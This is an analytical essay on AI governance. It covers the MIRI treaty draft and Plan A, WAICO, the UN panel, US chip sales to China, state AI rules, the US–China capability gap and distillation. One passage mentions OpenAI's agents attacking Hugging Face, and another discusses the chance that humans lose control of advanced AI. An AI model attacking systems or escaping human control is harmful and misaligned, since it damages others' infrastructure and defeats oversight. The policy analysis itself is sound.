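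Limits on compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and those 16 chips could train it in a week. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Such checks may be feasible, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but the ban would stop scientists from studying some subjects.

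Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions. If they still tried to build superintelligence, members could act to disrupt the project. The treaty would use the same pressure as the export controls Anthropic favors, except that China would help apply it.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up America's lead and many benefits of better AI, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it. They propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence.

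They also respond to the fear that so much monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Without a treaty, they argue, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. That is a reasonable answer about future systems, but it only partly addresses Amodei's concern about autocracies. Under the treaty, a government could still use existing models for surveillance, and China would gain a say over AI research in every member country.

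Anthropic's alternative to a long halt is to have AI do much of the work of making AI safe. MIRI's researchers describe this as a key focus of the company's alignment team. They accept that it might work but regard it as a gamble, because the first AI systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might not be safe to rely on.

Requiring consensus gives both powers a veto, which makes the treaty acceptable to them but could also leave it out of date. If research continued in secret and training became more efficient, the Technical Body would have to lower its limits. The Director-General could do this immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either country could refuse.

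The draft also doesn't satisfy Ryan's demand for legitimacy, because most countries would have to follow rules that two governments had made. The council could add members or invite other countries to its discussions, but it would choose which ones.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published a less restrictive plan, *AI 2040*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's premise is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The plan is a year-by-year scenario, which the group calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

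The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains how the agreement works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. They then use power consumption and sales records to find existing chips. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of them. Both countries move these chips to licensed data centres, where each can audit the other's activity. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, although AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that human inspectors inside the laboratories could do the monitoring instead.

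Under Plan A, the two governments set a limit on AI's abilities and raise it together. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training and selling models within that limit. In the mid-2030s the governments pause when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use huge numbers of these systems, kept in secure data centres, to work on alignment. This resembles Anthropic's hope of using AI to make AI safe, but Plan A would allow several years for the work, and both governments would supervise it.

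The group expects the agreement to break down eventually, so it does not want a longer delay. Alexander cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. He also cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Another reason is the missing 1.5 percent of chips. If China hid that many and used them to train a military AI, the group calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret projects easier over time.

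In its draft, MIRI accepts these risks to gain more time for alignment research. Plan A would probably run out of time if alignment took thirty years. But MIRI's long halt would probably end before the work was finished if agreements between rivals usually fail within fifteen years. Nobody has good evidence on how long alignment will take, and the record of arms control gives only a rough idea of how long such agreements last.

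Critics of Plan A concentrate on the politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says the plan is "only half of a deal" because it explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute but not how they would make decisions. That gap matters more for Plan A than for MIRI's treaty. Under MIRI's draft, the existing limits remain if the council disagrees, but Plan A requires the two governments to keep agreeing on how fast to raise the limit. A country that thought the pace put it at a disadvantage could threaten to leave.

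Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Plan A gives China access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. A version that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The bargaining could also extend beyond data centres to the size of each country's economy. Alexander calculates that if advanced AI made the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, America's would be about nine times larger, relative to China's, after ten years. In the scenario, the two governments prevent this by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that both can monitor.

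Anthropic also objects that Plan A gives up the American lead as part of the bargain, whereas its own plan tries to increase that lead before bargaining seriously. Supporters of Plan A can answer that China has little reason to accept limits that leave it permanently behind, but that an enforced tie would suit it. In the scenario, the tie is one of the main reasons China agrees.

Other countries have even less influence than they would under MIRI's treaty. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Ryan criticised Amodei for giving developing countries a similar role.

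The Carnegie Endowment (2026) objects more generally to putting a joint agreement first. Even leading scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so Carnegie thinks agreeing to identical measures matters far less than each country improving its own safety work. It still wants the two governments to stay in contact, which would let each see more of what the other is doing. This view fits Anthropic's programme of national rules and limited cooperation better than it fits either treaty. But it depends on both countries having time to learn before competition pushes them into something dangerous.

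### The organisations that already exist

Two new international bodies already work on AI, but neither has powers like those in the treaty plans. The 40 experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are charged with assessing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publishing a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. The panel can give governments a common set of facts, but it can't inspect a company or require a state to do anything.

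China founded the other body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement there to establish it. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), and WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance at the time. Most of the members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders. WAICO operates outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing ceremony.

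Fast Company Middle East describes WAICO as a platform for members to work together on AI policy, development and governance. Published accounts of the agreement mention consultation and shared benefits, but no inspectors, limits on training or penalties. For now, WAICO's most concrete attraction may be practical help. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries and says the launch gives the Global South a stronger voice.

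WAICO gives both sides of the argument some support. Ryan could point out that countries with no role in a democratic coalition now have an alternative, so a closed group may encourage a rival one. Anthropic could answer that Beijing is using WAICO to gain influence over standards and infrastructure, which is a reason for democracies to organise first. Neither WAICO nor the UN panel can tell the American and Chinese governments what laboratories in the other country are training.

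## The case for selling chips, light rules and no global body

The Trump administration wants international bodies for AI to stay as weak as the UN panel and WAICO. Like Anthropic, it isn't asking for a global agency, but it rejects most of the rest of Anthropic's programme. Its main corporate ally has been the chip designer Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump for months to reopen the Chinese market. Trump describes AI as a race that the United States must win against China, but Huang says the Chinese are competitors and "not our enemies", and has sought to sell them better chips than Trump would allow.

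### Why the administration rejects a global body

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that whoever won in AI would win overall. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he compared people who fear AI to those who warned about global warming, and that he said he would not "stifle growth". But he said the government would watch the technology and use its existing law enforcement powers where necessary.

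Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, gave the Security Council a fuller argument the next day. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express, so the Council should help governments share good practice and build their own expertise. He also said that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). He thought a pause was unnecessary because the United States was already doing enough. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* lists his examples, which include testing new models with their developers and coordinating repairs to software vulnerabilities.

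The first reason is partly persuasive. Few governments can test a frontier model, so if they all negotiated detailed rules now, they might well regulate the wrong things. Anthropic made much the same argument against strict American rules in 2023. But this is a reason to start with scientific assessment, which an international body could do. Sharing experts might also be cheaper for a small country than hiring its own. The second reason doesn't help a country like Australia, whose voters have no say in Congress over the OpenAI agents that reach its websites.

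The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that Kratsios argued in New Delhi in February 2026 that no country can build everything AI requires. He said real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available, which the United States would gladly export. Four months later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. A country that depends on American AI is therefore subject to decisions in Washington that it can't appeal.

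The administration does make agreements with other governments. In June Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said the administration was talking to allies about coordinated responses to some national security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). In November Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These efforts resemble the narrow agreements that Amodei requested at the UN. But Amodei also wants common rules for developers, such as shared testing standards, which the administration opposes.

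### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Huang assumes that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from somebody. If Washington stops Nvidia from supplying them, he argues, they will buy from Huawei and other Chinese firms, which can spend the money on developing better chips. According to Patria.cz's *Vítězství pro Nvidii*, Huang used his close relationship with Trump to argue that restrictions only help such national champions. Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* quotes an interview in which he called the restrictions a mistake that would be "hard to unwind".

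Sales could also keep China dependent on American technology. Engineers who have written software for Nvidia's chips must adapt it before switching to Huawei's, so a company that has bought Nvidia's chips has a reason to buy them again. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials came to think that selling China an older chip, while withholding the newest ones, could slow its progress towards self-sufficiency without giving up the American lead.

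Like the case for export controls, this argument depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. Huang has called the fears in Amodei's September essay overblown. If Huang is right, AI is a very large but fairly normal industry, and it makes sense to worry about who will dominate the chip market in 2040. On Amodei's timeline, Huawei's later market share hardly matters. Trump describes a race with one winner, which is closer to Amodei's view and makes it harder for Trump than for Huang to justify selling chips to China.

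### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit within earlier American limits, but the Commerce Department stopped its export in April 2025. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge related to the controls, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The department reversed its decision in August, under a deal that gave the US government 15 percent of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and production ended later that month, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*.

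When Trump agreed to H200 sales that December, he limited them to approved customers and raised the government's share to 25 percent. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) that the H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, industry and taxpayers.

The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. Until then the Commerce Department had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips, and now it would judge each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

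- The exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers must screen their own customers and follow other export compliance procedures.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The chips are subject to a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

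The last two conditions explain the odd route the chips take. TSMC makes them in Taiwan and ships them to the United States, where the government collects its tariff before Nvidia exports them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government takes its share as an import duty.

By March 2026 Nvidia had licences and orders and was restarting production. The United States eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, about 2 percent of its total revenue. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason.

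Both sides can cite Beijing's restrictions on American chips. Chinese officials would have little reason to keep the chips out if they thought sales did no harm to China's own industry, so the restrictions support Huang's claim that sales hurt Huawei. But they also show that Beijing can refuse to become dependent on American chips. It can admit enough to help its best AI developers and block the rest to protect its chipmakers. China would then get the compute without giving the United States much leverage.

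Selling a few chips won't take much business from Huawei, but selling many would erode the advantage the administration wants to keep. Just before Trump's announcement, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that H200 exports could cut the American lead in AI compute in 2026 from about tenfold to fivefold or less, according to Patria.cz. The 50 percent cap is an attempt at a compromise, but neither Huang nor the administration has shown that any quantity would achieve both aims.

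### Where Washington and Nvidia disagree

Nvidia also asked to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the administration never agreed. Trump has kept the controls on the best chips and on chipmaking machines, so he and Amodei agree on more than their public quarrel suggests. They differ partly for diplomatic reasons. China can restrict exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and NDTV describes this threat as the main constraint on tougher American measures.

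In mid-November 2026 the administration nevertheless acted against Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, a loophole Anthropic had complained about in May. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H200s. The rule also requires licences for some exports to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries.

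The administration was divided over this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it but described it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats that wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The law firm adds that the bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. A company challenging the rule in court could cite both the advice and the bureau's support for the bill.

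Nvidia's influence also became less certain that month. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied trying to spy on him, and Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) notes that nobody had accused him or Nvidia of illegal sales. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. But Lau and colleagues report that the scandal led members of both parties to seek stricter export controls in the annual defence bill.

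### Fifty sets of rules

At home, the administration and much of the technology industry argue that companies can't keep up with fifty different sets of state rules. The trade group that Matt Schruers heads counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast points out, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the total depends heavily on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

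Some of the conflicts between laws are real. In Keith's report, Schruers gives the example that companies may have to verify users' ages while other rules limit the personal information they can collect or keep to do so. This is a good argument for harmonising rules on children's safety and privacy, but it has little bearing on the frontier safety laws that Anthropic backed, which resemble one another.

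The White House has opposed that kind of law too. Utah's HB 286 had the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in that chamber. HB 286 went further than SB 53 in some respects, including requiring a child protection plan for popular chatbots, but it mostly spared small companies, so their compliance costs can't explain such complete opposition.

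### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming startups. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't.

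Amodei replied a week later in the same statement that stressed how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on. He wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by damaging them. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption.

The thresholds mostly support him. He slightly overstates the exemption, because a smaller company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations still has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents. But very few startups will ever train one. At the speed MIRI's researchers assume in their draft treaty, 16 H100 chips would need roughly 200 years to train such a model. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under the law's rules for frontier developers.

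Sacks' charge fits Anthropic's newer proposals better. The June 2026 framework could cover a well-funded newcomer based only on its research spending and training compute, and the newcomer would then have to pay for risk reports and outside evaluators before it had sold anything. The November principles would add embedded evaluators and possible delays to training. Anthropic would have less to change, because it already has large safety teams and has volunteered for some of these measures. On the other hand, the regulator could block Anthropic's models too, and the company's products and research would be among the first to be slowed. If Anthropic only wanted to keep out competitors, it could have asked for rules that burdened it much less.

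Sacks made his accusation of fear-mongering nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack makes it harder to dismiss warnings about loss of control as a sales tactic, though it doesn't show that AI threatens human survival. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the policies it supports, because China provided at least a fifth of its data centre revenue before the 2025 restrictions.

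Even with light rules, the government has intervened in Anthropic's business. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and the administration held up the release of its Mythos model. After Amodei's September essay, Trump wrote that the government already had enormous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and mentioned Amodei by name. Under a statute with published thresholds, companies would at least know in advance what the government could require of them.

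## Do chip controls keep a lead large enough to slow down?

Amodei thinks American developers can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, whatever powers a regulator has. He already held this view in early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would "just jump ahead" if the United States slowed itself down, a common objection to American AI laws.

By this rule, a four-month lead would cover a third of a one-year pause, or a sixth of a two-year one. The plan therefore works only if the lead is longer or China slows down when the United States does.

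### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the lead by finding the first American model that did as well as the best Chinese model and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American.

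Two governments have made their own comparisons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US office that Amodei wants to set safety levels, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment separated tests with published questions from tests with secret ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a more recent result from Epoch.

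| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models and the frontier (Epoch AI) | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models (CAISI, in The Decoder) | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models (AI Security Institute, in NDTV) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
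| Chinese and American models on public tests (Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times) | Before June 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Chinese and American models on private tests (Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times) | Before June 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware) | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese developers "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to, so their models do better on tests with public questions. Private tests are probably a better guide to ability. Release dates also understate the American lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason.

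The four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, whatever country they come from. The best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, but Anthropic says Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed, and this kind of comparison would miss those models.

Some headlines report the gap in test scores instead of months, which makes the lead look much smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* says Stanford University's AI Index found that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent in October on a benchmark called LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. But a small difference in scores can represent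 a lot of progress. On Epoch's index, open-weight models trail closed ones by an average of 8 points, which is only about 5 percent of a leading model's score but similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap looks much larger on other scales, such as Artificial Analysis' index, where the best American model had 65 points in late November and the best Chinese one 47.

Even Epoch AI's own figures for the gap in points and the gap in months don't match. By its count, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points should take about seven months, not four. One likely reason is that progress comes in jumps. A new American model widens the gap in points on the day it appears, but the gap in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese model to match it. Rankings are also unstable. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and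 ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The sources also disagree about the trend. CAISI found that the gap was widening, the British institute found it narrowing, and Artificial Analysis' index showed it roughly steady. Most of this evidence fits a lead of six to ten months, well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

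### Chips, smuggling and rented data centres

In December 2025, Anthropic's national security policy chief told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra, 2025).

The United States has far more compute than China, but estimates of the gap vary. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world total at about 74 percent in October 2025. If China has about 15 percent, the advantage is about fivefold. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that warned against H200 sales, compares only the leading AI developers and gets a ratio of about 16 to 1, according to ChinaTalk. That ratio includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic cites an elevenfold advantage over China's entire AI sector, which assumes stricter controls.

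Based on how AI has improved with compute in the past, the Institute also calculates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months if all four added the same amount. If the H200 sales halved the American advantage, as the Institute thought they might, they would shorten the lead by about three months.

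China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs up to 2 quadrillion operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the work. If those figures are comparable, Huawei would need about 18 to 25 chips to match one of Nvidia's, and it makes far fewer chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips. But Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the real limits are advanced chips and memory, which spare power can't replace.

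Smuggling is much harder to measure, because prosecutions cover only the shipments that investigators catch. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth $2.5 billion, enough to buy about 80,000 H100 chips at the 2025 price that MIRI's researchers use. That is a large number for one company, since press reports put DeepSeek's total at 50,000 Hopper chips. The servers' value is similar to that of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October, but 80,000 chips is far fewer than the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

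Renting chips abroad is a harder loophole to close than copying American models, according to NDTV. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the outlet that enforcement would require monitoring data centres in several countries and would always be "a matter of degrees and effort".

The restrictions on rented compute that Washington introduced in November 2026 are a first test of whether closing a loophole slows Chinese developers. Within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported spare capacity in Asian data centres. Anthropic's theory predicts both. But one company's delay doesn't show that the whole industry will fall further behind, and Chinese developers may find other suppliers. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months, but that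 projection assumes that a crackdown on copying also succeeds.

### How much copying is worth

Distillation lets Chinese developers partly make up for their shortage of chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can target particular skills by carefully choosing which prompts to send to the stronger model. Companies often legitimately distill their own models into smaller ones. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

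Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these, mostly on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. In September Anthropic reported a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total. It also accused Moonshot of passing nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's users to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as its own.

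These counts come from Anthropic, which benefits if the US government acts on them. China calls the American accusations groundless. But the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency made a similar accusation in September, and OpenAI and Google have also reported such campaigns.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes each might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The February total would then be 160 to 400 billion tokens, or 1 to 3 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. The Alibaba campaign would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. Even the smaller amount could matter, because developers use such material mainly in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. Qian cites an estimate that these stages will take 55 percent of OpenAI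 and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024.

The Institute for Progress estimates that China's shortage of compute should put it 13 months behind, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. This fits the observed lag of about seven months, but the estimate rests on limited evidence, including DeepSeek's published experiments with R1. ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following a leader is larger. A company that is a few months behind can buy training data more cheaply, skip methods that failed for others, and perhaps steal secrets or even a whole model.

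*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) disagrees. It accepts that answers from a frontier model give a new model a good start in learning to reason, but says they are far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects that Americans blame a whole country for what three companies did. That objection weakened in September, when Anthropic added Alibaba and Xiaomi to those three.

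Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that copying has limits. Even a company that understood a rival's new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy their rivals' results.

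American companies are now making distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who harvest answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99 percent less data as a result, though it expects them to find ways around the new defences. Coding may be the hardest skill to protect, because a customer can see each action a model takes as it edits files and runs tests, and can check whether the code works. A rival can learn from this without seeing the model's reasoning.

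### How long a lead lasts if the leader slows down

The usual measures of the lead don't directly answer Amodei's question. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago American models were as good as China's are now from how long China will need to reach the present frontier. A country deciding whether to pause needs the second figure, but it is a forecast and much less certain than the first.

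If Chinese developers make part of their progress by following American ones, catching up will take them longer than the measured gap suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts that gap at four to eight months but estimates China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that China is six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers.

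On the Institute's figures, China would be 13 months behind if it relied on its own chips and research, and distillation halves that gap to 6.5 months. If American developers halted for six months while Chinese developers continued, the gap without distillation would shrink to 7 months. Distillation would reduce it to 3.5 months if it still halved the gap. China would have less left to copy as it caught up, and it would draw level if the halt lasted 13 months.

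This result depends on distillation helping Chinese developers less as they get closer. If it instead gives them a fixed boost of 6.5 months, which they keep when American progress stops, they would catch up in half the time. If *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* is right that distillation matters little, the measured gap would be close to the real one, and they would also catch up in about seven months.

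An American halt could therefore last between six and a half and 13 months before China caught up. A one-year halt would be possible only near the top of that range and would use up nearly the whole lead. A two-year halt would outlast the lead. But Amodei is asking for a slowdown rather than a halt. At half speed, the United States would use up its lead half as fast, so the slowdown could last 13 to 26 months.

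Other ways of slowing down might shorten the lead less. If American companies gave up half the compute they use to develop new models, they would lose about three months of lead on the Institute's scale, because each further step in ability multiplies the compute required. If they delayed releasing finished models by six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to copy them, so the lead might hardly change. ChinaTalk points out that such a delay allows time for testing but doesn't slow progress inside the companies, where Amodei now sees the greatest danger.

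To halt for two years without falling behind, the United States would need an underlying lead of about 24 months, 11 more than the Institute's estimate. If each doubling of the compute advantage continues to add a little over three months to the lead, the advantage would have to grow from 16-fold to about 170-fold. Amodei speaks of widening the lead over three to five years. To reach 170-fold in that time, the advantage would have to grow 1.6- to 2.2-fold every year.

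Chip controls could conceivably keep a lead large enough to slow down. The forecast that Anthropic cites has Huawei's output falling from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027, which is about the pace needed. But it covers only new chips from one Chinese company. Chinese developers also use older chips, licensed imports, smuggled servers and rented data centres, so the United States would have to cut off most of those supplies and keep them cut off. The effect of a 170-fold compute advantage is also untested, and the extra compute might add less than past experience suggests.

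The record so far is not encouraging. The United States restricted chip exports throughout 2023 to 2025, and the Chinese lag averaged seven months without growing steadily. The target requires the underlying lead to grow by two to four months every year. Anthropic can reply that the government left large loopholes open and that China might have caught up completely without the controls. The November restrictions will give a better idea of what tighter controls can do, but probably only after some of the systems Amodei fears have arrived. If powerful AI is two years away, even a policy that met his schedule would have produced an underlying lead of only 17 to 20 months by then.

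### Slowing without an agreement

If China slows when the United States does, American regulation could slow the whole frontier without a treaty. *America First* makes this argument, and calls it odd that people who say China copies American models also say China would race ahead without them. It acknowledges that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets" and calls for measuring how much each foreign model depends on American ones. ChinaTalk similarly concludes, from better evidence, that the United States could regulate on its own without losing its lead.

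The argument counts against Amodei's rule because he may be underestimating, perhaps by half, how long the United States can safely slow down. But it supports much of his policy and strengthens his case for regulating American companies before reaching an agreement with China.

The value of blocking distillation also depends on whether copying is worth less as the gap closes. If it is, a complete block would double the visible lead from 6.5 to 13 months, but China would need 13 months to catch up with a halted frontier with or without the block. If distillation instead gives China a fixed boost, blocking it would add 6.5 months to a possible halt. A block would be useful in either case because it would keep the most dangerous abilities out of Chinese models for longer, but Anthropic should not assume that American developers could stop for every month it adds to the visible lead.

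Theft could matter more than any of this. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from able to keep a determined government out of their systems. If they race ahead, China might steal each breakthrough soon after they make it. A slowdown that gave them time to improve security could therefore give the United States a larger lead later, even if it shortened the lead at first.

The group also uses made-up numbers to illustrate what a slowdown might achieve. In its example, full-speed development takes a year and a half to get from AI that can do all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control. If regulation used the American lead well, that chance might fall to about 40 percent. The example shows why someone who thinks the danger is that high would want to use the lead to slow down, and why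 a year might not be enough. The group expects domestic rules alone to gain "at most a year or so", compared with years or even decades under an international agreement.

### What the lead consists of

A lead measured in months also doesn't show which abilities a country is ahead in. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a country leads on, by how much and for how long. The United States could have the best model for difficult mathematics while China puts AI into more factories and vehicles. In Bauschard's view, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example when one country can break into weapons systems and the other can't detect or stop it.

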